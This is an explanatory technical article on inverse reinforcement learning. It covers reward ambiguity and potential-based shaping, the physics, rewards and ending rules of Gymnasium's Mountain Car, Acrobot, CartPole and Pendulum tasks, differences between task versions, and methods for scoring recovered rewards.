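# Classic control tasks as tests of inverse reinforcement learning: Mountain Car, Acrobot, CartPole and Pendulum

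## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover, and how it is tested

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an expert's goal, written as a numerical reward function, from the expert's behaviour, assuming that the expert acts optimally or nearly so. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal control behaviour reveals the cost function behind it (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the problem into machine learning with three algorithms for solving it.

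Researchers often test IRL methods on small simulated control tasks. Four common ones are Mountain Car (an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley), Acrobot (a two-link arm must swing its tip up), CartPole (a cart must keep a pole upright) and Pendulum (a motor must swing a pendulum up and hold it there). Each task has a known, hand-written reward, so researchers can check an IRL method's result against it. How much this check proves depends on what a reward is and how much of it can be inferred from behaviour.

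### Rewards, policies and returns

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with the exit in cell 4. The robot has two buttons, left and right, and each press moves it one cell, except that pressing left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. It loses one point for every step outside the exit. Once it reaches the exit, it stays there and loses no more points. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-dimensional grid with the same scoring.

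The cells are the *states*, and the buttons are the *actions*. The *transition dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action. The *reward* is the number attached to each step, here −1 or 0. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process (MDP).

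The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always press right", cell 3 has value −1, because one step remains. Cell 2 has value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and cell 1 has −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, which is called the Bellman equation. A robot that always presses left loses one point at every step forever, so the value of any cell outside the exit is −10. No policy has higher values than "always press right", so it is optimal.

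Finding that policy from the reward is the ordinary, or forward, problem of reinforcement learning. In the inverse problem, the observer sees the robot start in cell 1 and press right three times, and knows how the buttons work, but does not know the points. Kang (2026) emphasizes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that such data contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards. Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem formally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner receives an MDP without its reward, plus a set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions), and must find the reward that "best explains" them. The reward built into the task is the *true reward*, and the reward the method returns is the *recovered reward*.

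### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Requiring the reward to "best explain" the demonstrations is a weak constraint, because a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration. Under that reward, every policy earns a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

Inverse reinforcement learning also cannot recover the scale of the reward. If the penalty for each step is 60 points instead of one, all returns are multiplied by 60 and their order stays the same, so the robot's path cannot be used to distinguish the two rewards.

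A less obvious freedom is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for a step from state s to state s' with

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving the old return minus Φ of the first state plus γ^T times Φ of the last. The first-state term is the same for every policy, and the last-state term is zero if Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition. Under this condition, the ranking of policies cannot change.

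The rewards can change greatly. In the corridor, let Φ be the optimal value function, which is −2.71, −1.9, −1 and 0 for the four cells.

| Cell | True reward, either button | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.729 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1.539 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1.71 |

Always pressing right is optimal under both the true reward and the shaped one. The true reward amounts to "get out quickly", while the shaped reward looks more like "never press left" and no longer visibly refers to the exit.

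Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that positive scaling and shaping are the only changes to a reward that are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged without further assumptions about the MDP. Within a particular MDP, other changes can work too. For example, the expert's policy is also optimal under a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the expert did in that state and 0 otherwise, although this reward only copies the policy and contains no goal. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that share the same optimal actions. For any assignment of values to states, the set includes every reward under which the optimal actions attain exactly those values and all other actions fall short.

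How large the set is depends on the expert. One that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much, as Rolland and colleagues note in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Much of the theory therefore assumes a slightly random expert, who picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. Small differences in value then show up as differences in frequency. Even so, a count of unknowns gives a gap. With 100 states and 3 actions there are 300 rewards to find, but the expert's probabilities add up to one in each state, so they supply only 200 independent numbers. Cao and colleagues proved that the 100 missing numbers are exactly the values of the states. For any value function v that one cares to choose, there is one reward that produces the observed policy:

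f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, λ sets how random the expert's actions are, and E is the average over possible next states. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with Φ = −v.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the expert's whole policy, but real demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited. For example, a robot that starts in cell 2 and goes right never enters cell 1. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's route better than following it.

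### Copying the expert and recovering the goal

If the robot only has to get through the same corridor, any fitting reward that singles out "always right" is enough. The choice among these rewards can matter when something changes. Suppose a technician swaps the wires, so that the right button now moves the robot left. Under the true reward, the robot should now press left. But if a learner has stored the shaped reward as a table of cells and buttons, the table still gives zero for "right" and a penalty for "left". A robot trained on that table presses right, backs into the wall and stays there, because that earns the highest possible return under the table.

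Storing the reward by cell, button and next cell does not always solve the problem. Before the swap, pressing right in cell 2 never led to cell 1, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can take any expected value.

Changing the discount factor can do similar damage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example that starts with zero reward and adds shaping around a single state, using a discount factor γ₁. An agent that plans with γ₁ is indifferent between all policies. With a different factor γ₂, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each later visit to that state leaves a remainder proportional to γ₁ − γ₂. An agent that plans with γ₂ will therefore seek out or avoid the state, even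 though the original reward was zero everywhere.

This is why reward recovery and imitation need separate names. The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy directly to the recorded state-action pairs without using a reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a driver crossing a city as fast as possible. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction but have no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the driver never used. A method that learns the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a new route.

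Some methods called IRL are closer to imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and search for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. If the two vectors of totals are within ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng note that the method may never find the expert's reward, but the policy it finds performs about as well as the expert's, which was their aim.

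Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that imitation can be enough where the demonstrations come from, such as a closed test track, but that the reward is useful when the policy has to work on city streets. Arora and Doshi likewise argue that a reward carries over to new conditions more easily than a policy does. That is a fair argument about the true reward, but a recovered reward may not carry over, as the corridor example shows.

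More varied demonstrations help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from a slightly random expert determine the reward up to an added constant if they are given under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert performs next, and their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Most tests on the classic control tasks use only one expert in one environment.

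### The test in five steps

Researchers can't check the reward inferred from a human driver's behavior against the true one, because nobody can look up the true one. They can make this check in simulated tasks, where the true reward is known.

1. Choose a task whose reward is known, such as Mountain Car.
2. Train an expert on that reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning or planning method.
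3. Record demonstrations: the expert's states, usually with its actions, but not its rewards.
4. Run the IRL method on the recordings. It may use the simulator, but not the true reward.
5. Score what comes back.

Each step can go wrong in a different way. The expert in step 2 may be poorly trained, but the method in step 4 will usually treat it as optimal or close to it. The recordings in step 3 leave out the rewards, but they may still show where each episode stopped, which in some tasks reveals a lot about the reward. In step 4, the researchers already know the true reward when they choose what form the recovered reward may take, and this can bias their choice.

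The ambiguity makes step 5 difficult. Subtracting the recovered reward from the true one makes little sense when a reward twice as large is just as good. Researchers more often run a *retraining test*, in which they train a new policy on the recovered reward and measure its return under the true one. If they do this in the task where the expert performed, a reward that merely encodes the expert's habits can pass, as the shaped table from the corridor would. A *transfer test* repeats the retraining test after a change to the physics, the starting states or some other condition. The same table would fail a transfer test that swapped the wires.

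### What changes when states are continuous

The corridor has four states, so its reward fits in a short list. A CartPole state consists of four real numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Dividing the range of each into only 100 intervals would give 100 million cells.

An inverse reinforcement learning method needs a *function class*, a family of reward functions with a manageable number of adjustable parameters. The simplest is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a), where the researcher supplies the features φ and the method finds the weights w. A neural network is more flexible. The choice of class determines much of what the data leave open, including the reward in states the expert never visited. If the class is too narrow, it may not contain the true reward, and a very flexible class leaves most of the ambiguity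 unresolved.

Continuous states also upset the mathematics of fitting. For a finite MDP with a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell showed that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as any other action would. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introductory article, gives the condition in matrix form:

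(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ⪰ 0 for every other action a.

P₁ holds the transition probabilities under the expert's action, P_a holds those under the alternative, and R lists the rewards. The condition gives one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action, which a standard linear programme can handle. With infinitely many states, there are infinitely many inequalities. The workaround in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) is to check the condition at a sample of states, restrict the reward to a sum of features, and penalise violations instead of forbidding them, in case no such reward satisfies every inequality.

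The ambiguity also remains when states are described more precisely. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results for slightly random experts to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. With fixed dynamics and a fixed distribution of starting states, the expert's behaviour still determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes in places the expert reaches with probability zero.

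The forward problem also gets harder. In the corridor, a few rounds of arithmetic give the exact optimal policy. In a continuous task, the usual methods learn from samples and approximate the value function or the policy, often with a neural network, and they may stop short of the optimum. Most IRL methods run such a solver inside a loop that adjusts the reward, improves the policy for that reward and compares the result with the expert. A retraining test then runs a solver again. A low score can therefore mean that the reward is wrong or that the solver failed to learn from a good reward. Running the same solver on the true reward, with the same amount of training, is an easy way to find out which.

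## The control tasks: physics, rewards and ending rules

The usual implementations of these tasks are in Gymnasium, a free Python library that the Farama Foundation maintains. It succeeded OpenAI Gym, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in their paper *Gymnasium*, call the de facto standard of the preceding years. Gymnasium has five classic control tasks because Mountain Car comes in two versions.

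An episode in Gymnasium ends by *termination* when the task reaches a final state, such as the car reaching the flag or the pole tipping too far, and by *truncation* when the step limit runs out, whatever the state. No rewards can follow a termination, so the final state has a value of zero. After a truncation the task could have continued, so a learning algorithm should estimate the rewards still to come. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car. If the race terminates at the finish line, the car can be on course to crash just beyond it without losing any reward. If the step limit is reached there instead, the driver should behave as if the race continued.

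### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag near the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, the task first appeared in Andrew Moore's 1990 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*. The thesis is about robots that store all their past experiences and look up the closest one to predict what an action will do. Singh and Sutton (1996) later used the task in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* to test a learning method on continuous states.

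The state consists of the car's position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: throttle left (a = 0), no throttle (a = 1) and throttle right (a = 2). The car starts at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, close to the lowest point of the valley at about −0.52. Each step changes the state as follows:

v' = v + 0.001(a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x)

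x' = x + v'

The 0.001 term is the engine's push and the 0.0025 term is the pull of gravity. If the car hits the wall at the left edge, its velocity drops to zero.

A car starts at rest at x = −0.5 with full throttle to the right. The cosine of −1.5 is about 0.071, so gravity subtracts about 0.00018 from the 0.001 that the engine adds. After one step, the car's velocity is about 0.00082 and its position is about −0.4992.

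The slope is gentle there and gets steeper further up. Gravity is stronger than the engine wherever 0.0025 cos(3x) is greater than 0.001, or cos(3x) is greater than 0.4, which is from about x = −0.39 to x = 0.39. A car standing still anywhere in that stretch will roll back to the left, even at full throttle.

The car can still cross this stretch if it enters fast enough. Treating the motion as continuous, a car that starts from rest at x₀ and drives right at full throttle has a velocity given by

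½v² = 0.001(x − x₀) − (0.0025/3)(sin 3x − sin 3x₀).

For x₀ = −0.5, the right-hand side falls to zero at about x = −0.27, where the car stops and rolls back. To get over the steep part, it has to begin its run at about x = −0.85 or further left. A single push to the left from −0.5 takes it only to about −0.83, so it first drives right, then left as it rolls back, and then right all the way to the flag.

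The reward is −1 on every step, including the one that reaches the flag, so the return is minus the number of steps. The episode terminates when x is at least 0.5, and the library truncates it after 200 steps. Every episode in which the car fails to reach the flag therefore returns −200, so a learner gets the same return from every policy it tries until its first success. This is why Towers and colleagues single out Mountain Car as hard to solve without a deliberate way of exploring.

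One such way is to start with value estimates that are too high. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Richard Sutton trained a Mountain Car learner that took no random actions. Its estimates all started at zero and each step gave a reward of −1, so the estimates for actions it had tried fell below those for untried ones. Sutton's plot of the estimates at step 428 already has a definite shape, although the car had not yet reached the goal.

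### Continuous Mountain Car

The second version keeps the hill and the starting states but lets the agent choose any force u between −1 and 1. The engine adds 0.0015u to the velocity at each step, so its maximum strength is 1.5 times that of the discrete car's engine. Gravity is now stronger than the engine at full throttle only where cos(3x) is greater than 0.6, between about x = −0.31 and x = 0.31, but the car must still back up first.

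The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* gives a quite different reward of −0.1u² on each step, plus 100 on the step that reaches the goal. The goal here is at x = 0.45, and an episode is truncated after 999 steps. A car that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full throttle scores 100 − 10 = 90.

Without discounting, this reward gives no bonus for speed. If the car takes 200 steps at half throttle instead, it loses only 5 points for its actions, because halving the force cuts the penalty for each step to a quarter. An expert trained on this version may therefore drive gently and rock more often, while an expert on the discrete version hurries. The Gym wiki's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, the original description of the environment, warns that the reward is unusual, because in most published work the aim was to reach the goal as fast as possible, which favours switching between full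 throttle left and full throttle right.

A car that stands still for the whole episode scores zero, while one that drives at full throttle for 999 steps without reaching the goal scores −99.9. According to the wiki, an agent that doesn't find the goal early can therefore learn to stop moving, after which it will never find the goal. A demonstration from such an agent would show a car sitting in the valley, and an IRL method that treats it as optimal would search for a reward function that favours standing still.

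### Acrobot

Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed pivot. Sutton compares it to a gymnast on a high bar who can't exert torque on the bar with the hands and has to swing up by bending at the waist. Robotics researchers had already studied the device when Sutton turned it into a learning task in the same 1996 paper, as a larger and harder companion to Mountain Car.

The state has four variables, two angles and two angular velocities. The angle θ₁ of the first link is zero when the link points straight down, and θ₂ is the angle of the second link relative to the first. The agent applies a torque τ of −1, 0 or 1 at the joint between the links. With Sutton's constants put in (links of length 1 and mass 1, gravity 9.8), the equations of motion printed in the paper become

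θ̈₂ = [τ + (d₂/d₁)φ₁ − φ₂] / (1.25 − d₂²/d₁)

θ̈₁ = −(d₂θ̈₂ + φ₁) / d₁

where

d₁ = 3.5 + cos θ₂

d₂ = 1.25 + 0.5 cos θ₂

φ₂ = 4.9 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

φ₁ = 14.7 sin θ₁ + φ₂ − (0.5θ̇₂² + θ̇₁θ̇₂) sin θ₂.

Two dots mark an acceleration and one dot marks a velocity. The terms d₁ and d₂ measure how hard the arm is to turn in its current shape, and φ₁ and φ₂ collect gravity and the forces that the moving links exert on each other. When the arm hangs straight down at rest, a torque of 1 accelerates the second link by about 1.76 and the first by about −0.68, so the links start to swing in opposite directions. When the second link is horizontal, gravity exerts a torque of 4.9 on it, almost five times what the motor can supply, so the arm has to build up its swing over several passes.

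In the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot*, all four state variables start at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. The episode terminates when

−cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂) > 1.

The left-hand side is the height of the free end above the pivot, in link lengths, so the free end must rise more than one link length above the pivot. The height ranges from −2 when the arm hangs straight down to 2 when it stands straight up. A straight arm (θ₂ = 0) meets the condition when it is more than 120 degrees from hanging. Each step earns a reward of −1, except the step that reaches the target height, which earns 0. An episode lasts at most 500 steps.

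### CartPole

CartPole is the oldest of the learning tasks. The version in Gymnasium follows a 1983 article by Barto, Sutton and Anderson on neuron-like learning elements. An unpowered joint connects an upright pole to a cart on a frictionless track. The agent can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. If the pole leans to the right, pushing the cart to the right moves it back under the pole.

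The four state variables are the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ and their velocities. Lecture notes in George Washington University's *Addressing Sparse Rewards* give the acceleration of the cart as

ẍ = [F + ml(θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ)] / (M + m).

F is the push, M and m are the masses of the cart and the pole, and l is the distance from the joint to the pole's centre of mass. The term in brackets after ml is the effect of the swinging pole on the cart. The simulator uses Euler's method to update position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, adding to each its current rate of change multiplied by a short time interval.

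According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. The episode terminates when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and the library truncates it at 500 steps. The declared observation range extends twice as far, to 24 degrees and 4.8 units. Episodes therefore cannot continue in three quarters of the declared combinations of position and angle, and a reward model fitted over the whole range has almost no data for most of it.

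The reward is +1 on every step, including the step on which the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps in the episode, up to 500.

In May 2024 the library's developers added an option called `sutton_barto_reward`, which gives a reward of 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step that ends in failure. This seems to change the goal, because without discounting, an episode in which the pole falls at step 10 has the same total reward, −1, as one in which it falls at step 400. Under the default reward, the totals are 10 and 400.

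With discounting, though, the two rewards have the same optimal policies if we ignore the step limit. For example, with γ = 0.99, we can multiply the optional reward by 99 and add potential-based shaping with Φ = −100 in every state where the episode continues and Φ = 0 once it has ended. An ordinary step then earns 0 + 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, and the failing step earns −99 + 0 + 100 = 1, which is exactly the default reward. An IRL method that returned "zero, and −1 for falling" for an expert trained on "+1 for every step" would therefore be correct.

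### Pendulum

Pendulum is a standard problem from control theory. A rod hangs from a fixed point, and the agent has to swing it upright and hold it there by applying a torque u between −2 and 2. The angle θ is zero when the rod is upright. In the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the rod starts at any angle, with an angular velocity between −1 and 1.

With the default gravity of 10 and a rod of unit mass and length, gravity accelerates the rod away from upright by 15 sin θ, and the motor adds 3u, which is at most 6. Gravity is stronger than the motor wherever |sin θ| is greater than 0.4, from about 24 to 156 degrees on either side of upright. A rod that starts low has to swing back and forth to get upright, for much the same reason that the car has to back up.

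The reward for each step is

r = −(θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001u²),

with θ measured between −π and π. It is at most zero, for a rod that stands upright and motionless without any torque, and at least −16.27. A rod hanging motionless earns −9.87. One that races through the upright position at the maximum speed of 8 earns −6.4, so getting to the top isn't enough and the rod has to stop there.

The three terms differ greatly in size. Full torque lowers the reward by only 0.004 per step, about as much as leaning 3.6 degrees from upright. If an IRL method got the torque term badly wrong, the error would be hard to detect from the expert's behaviour or the return.

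Pendulum has no termination condition, so every episode lasts 200 steps whether the rod is up or down, and a recording's length gives no information about the goal. The return depends heavily on where the rod starts. A rod that starts near upright can score close to zero, but one that starts at the bottom accumulates negative reward throughout the swing-up. An average over a few episodes may therefore reflect the starting angles more than the policy.

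### The five tasks side by side

| | Mountain Car | Continuous Mountain Car | Acrobot | CartPole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in Gymnasium | MountainCar-v0 | MountainCarContinuous-v0 | Acrobot-v1 | CartPole-v1 | Pendulum-v1 |
| Origin | Thesis, 1990 | Later variant of Mountain Car | Paper, 1996 | Article, 1983 | Control theory |
| State | Position, velocity | Position, velocity | Two angles, two angular velocities | Cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity | Angle, angular velocity |
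| Actions | Left, none, right | Force from −1 to 1 | Torque of −1, 0 or 1 | Push left or right | Torque from −2 to 2 |
| Start | x from −0.6 to −0.4, at rest | x from −0.6 to −0.4, at rest | All variables within 0.1 of zero | All variables within 0.05 of zero | Any angle, velocity from −1 to 1 |
| Reward per step | −1 | −0.1u², plus 100 at the goal | −1, but 0 at the goal | +1 | −(θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001u²) |
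| Termination | x ≥ 0.5 | x ≥ 0.45 | Free end more than one link above the pivot | Pole beyond 12° or cart beyond 2.4 | None |
| Truncation | 200 steps | 999 steps | 500 steps | 500 steps | 200 steps |

Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step, and CartPole gives +1. Neither reward depends on the flag or the pole, so the goal comes from the ending rule. Ending the episode stops the losses in Mountain Car and the gains in CartPole. If Mountain Car gave +1 per step instead, the best policy would be to stay away from the flag. A learner that knows when episodes end therefore already knows a good deal about the goal. Because the true reward is constant, researchers also can't test a recovered reward by correlating it with the true one.

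In MDP theory, Mountain Car's reward is not quite constant. Towers and colleagues note that termination is usually represented as a final state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. The reward is then −1 until the car reaches the flag and 0 afterwards, as in the corridor with its exit. But the library doesn't simulate that final state, so the recordings don't include it unless the researcher adds it.

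Acrobot's reward changes only at the goal, on a single step per episode. Continuous Mountain Car's bonus is just as rare, but its penalty on actions applies at every step and gives the expert a second aim besides reaching the goal. Only Pendulum's reward varies from state to state throughout the episode, so of the five tasks, it makes the most sense to compare the recovered reward with the true one state by state in Pendulum.

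### Versions that make scores hard to compare

Published scores on CartPole or Acrobot may come from different versions of the task. The step limit of both rose from 200 to 500 between version 0 and version 1. This raised a perfect CartPole score from 200 to 500, and the library's threshold for solving the task rose from 195 to 475. An Acrobot agent that never reaches the target height used to score −200 and now scores −500. The newer Acrobot also gives the sine and cosine of each angle in its observations, instead of the angle itself. In IRL, a reward built as a weighted sum of the observations can therefore express different goals in the two versions.

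Rewards also vary. In gym_rs, a port of the library to the programming language Rust, Mountain Car gives a reward of 0 when the car reaches the flag, while Gymnasium gives −1. This adds a negligible one point to the score of a successful episode, but the reward is no longer constant. Sutton's Acrobot gives −1 on every step, while Gymnasium's gives 0 on reaching the goal. Continuous Mountain Car had its goal at 0.5 according to the Gym wiki, but the library now places it at 0.45. The wiki lists no step limit, only a remark that adding one might be a good idea. Some papers use Car on the Hill, a related task with its own physics and reward, so its scores aren't comparable with Mountain Car's either.

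Tasks with the same name can differ in difficulty because they start in different states. In Sutton's experiments, each Mountain Car trial began in a random non-goal state and continued until the car reached the goal. Some of those starts must have been close to the goal or already moving towards it, whereas every start in Gymnasium is at rest near the bottom. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* also list a fix to Mountain Car's starting bounds in July 2022, yet the task is still at version 0. Towers and colleagues say the library's convention is to assign a new version number whenever a change alters an environment's behaviour, but version numbers evidently don't reflect every such change.

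Sources conflict on what changed in version 1 of Pendulum. The October 2021 release notes call the change a minor fix to the physics, while the task's own page calls it a simplification of the equations with "no difference in behavior". Under the library's convention, a new version number suggests that something did change, so rerunning an older method is better than comparing a new result with its old Pendulum score.

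Acrobot has two versions of its equations of motion. The Farama Foundation reports that the equations in Sutton's 1996 paper are missing some terms, and that Sutton confirmed the published experiments used the complete equations from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Gymnasium uses the textbook's equations by default and offers the paper's as an option. The documentation is also unclear about whether the motor is noisy. The Farama Foundation's overview page, *Classic Control*, mentions noise on Acrobot's actions, but the task's own page calls the actions deterministic.

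Users can change the starting range when they reset a task, which is useful for transfer tests, but it is worth checking that the change took effect. The documentation's example for Mountain Car passes options called `x_init` and `y_init`, which are the names used in Pendulum's code. The starting position printed below the example is −0.464, inside the default range, so the options seem to have had no effect. A researcher who copied the example could run a transfer test without having changed the starting range.

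A more serious difference is in how the expert learned. Before version 0.26, released in September 2022, Gym by default reported the end of an episode with a single flag, "done", which covered both termination and truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives the correct targets for Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. After a termination, the target is just the last reward. Otherwise, including after a truncation, it is the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value of any action in the next state.

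If a programmer treats every "done" as a termination, a Mountain Car still stuck in the valley at step 200 gets a target of −1, the same as a car that has just reached the flag. In CartPole, a well-balanced pole at step 500 gets a target of 1, although with γ = 0.99 a pole that stays up forever is worth 100. The developers wrote in July 2022 that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms were wrong for this reason, and they blamed missing documentation. Many of these agents may still have learned good policies, but an expert trained on faulty targets may fall short of the near-optimal behaviour that IRL assumes, in ways its average score doesn't reveal.

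### Why researchers choose these tasks

The main advantage of these tasks is that they take little computation. Towers and colleagues recommend them for quick and simple evaluations of new algorithms, and the physics leaves out collisions between bodies and contact forces. Running copies of CartPole in separate processes is slower than running them one after another, because starting the processes takes more computation than the simulation itself. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* for October 2024 describe a version of CartPole that simulates many copies at once and runs thousands of times faster than the library's standard way of doing so. This speed is convenient in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it matters more in IRL because most IRL methods run a solver inside their own loop.

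The small number of state variables also helps. In the 1996 experiments, Sutton covered Mountain Car's two dimensions with ten overlapping 9-by-9 grids, or 810 tiles in total. Acrobot, with four dimensions, took 18,648 tiles, even though many of its grids left out one or more dimensions to save memory. Writing the reward as a sum of local features, one for each region of the state space, is easy for Mountain Car, takes some effort for Acrobot, and is impractical with dozens of dimensions.

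When a task has only two state variables, a researcher can also plot the reward. For Mountain Car, they can put position on one axis and velocity on the other, colour each point by the recovered reward, and see whether the reward peaks at the flag. The same works for Pendulum if they ignore the tiny torque term. CartPole and Acrobot have four variables, so each plot must hold two of them fixed.

Such plots are easy to misread. Mountain Car's true reward is a constant −1, so its plot is flat. Sutton's plots of the task show a curved surface, but that surface is the estimated number of steps to the goal from each state, which comes from the value function. A recovered reward that resembles this surface may still be good, since shaping can build the value function into the reward. But you can't tell from the plot alone whether it is good or is a poor reward that happens to be high near the flag.

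## How a recovered reward is scored

Scoring a recovered reward by its difference from the true one penalises harmless changes of scale and can miss a complete reversal of the goal. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that if all the rewards are tiny, a reward and its negative are close by this measure, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

Researchers score a recovered reward by plotting it, comparing its weights, correlating it with the true reward, or training a policy on it. More recently, they have used distances between rewards that ignore differences in scaling and shaping.

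### Plots and weights

A single heat map can show a Mountain Car reward only if the reward doesn't depend on the action. Otherwise it takes three, one for each action, and if the reward also depends on the next state, it has too many inputs to plot this way. Jenner and Gleave (2022) had this problem in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, so they plotted the reward against time over a few expert episodes.

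Before plotting, they removed shaping by fitting a potential Φ that made r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) either as close to zero as possible or as steady as possible from one step to the next. This can turn a flat plot into one with a single spike, even though both rewards represent the same goal. With γ = 0.99, if Φ is −100 in every Mountain Car state until the episode terminates and 0 afterwards, the true reward of −1 becomes 0 on every ordinary step (−1 − 99 + 100) and 99 on the step that reaches the flag (−1 + 0 + 100).

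When Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward by hand, their method recovered a simple curve without noise. Rewards they had learned from comparisons between pieces of episodes also became simpler but stayed noisy. They think the remaining noise reflects real errors in the learned reward, since no potential could remove it. Such a plot covers only the expert's route, though, and doesn't give a number to compare across methods.

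If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, researchers can compare the weights. They divide each weight vector by its length to remove the scale, then take the distance between the two vectors as the error. This error depends on the units of the features. Pendulum's true weights on θ², θ̇² and u² are −1, −0.1 and −0.001. If a researcher records the angle in degrees but keeps the speed in radians, the first weight shrinks to about −0.0003, although the reward is the same. A recovered reward with zero for that weight and the other two correct would not favor the upright position, yet its error would be only 0.003. Scaling all features to the same spread before fitting avoids this problem.

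Shaping is harder to handle because two very different weight vectors can describe equivalent rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) addresses this by fixing part of the reward in advance. For example, the researcher can require that one action, such as "no throttle", earns zero in every state, or that the rewards of all actions in a state average zero. For a slightly random expert, only one reward then fits the policy. To compare the two rewards fairly, the researcher must first convert the true reward to the same convention. Mountain Car's true reward needs this conversion under the "no throttle earns zero" rule because it gives −1 for coasting.

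### Correlating rewards and returns

The Pearson correlation ρ between two rewards over a sample of transitions doesn't depend on their scale or on any constant added to either. Work on reward comparison often converts it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. But adding a constant can change the best behavior. For example, adding 2 to Mountain Car's reward changes it from −1 to +1 per step, which keeps the car away from the flag.

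Shaping can also make this measure misleading. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tested it on a simulated task where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They shaped the true reward with a potential based on the distance to the goal. The Pearson distance between the shaped and true rewards was 0.64, not far from the value for unrelated rewards. Yet policies trained on the shaped reward earned an average true return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward.

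Correlating the returns of whole episodes removes most of the effect of shaping, because the shaping terms cancel except at the first and last states. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call the resulting distance episode return correlation. They show that shaping doesn't affect this distance if every episode has the same first and last state, but can push it towards either 0 or 1 if starts are random. In a task where a point moves along a line from a random start, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56. Pendulum is very susceptible to this error because it can start at any angle. In Mountain Car, every start is near the bottom of the valley, so a potential based on height hardly varies between starts.

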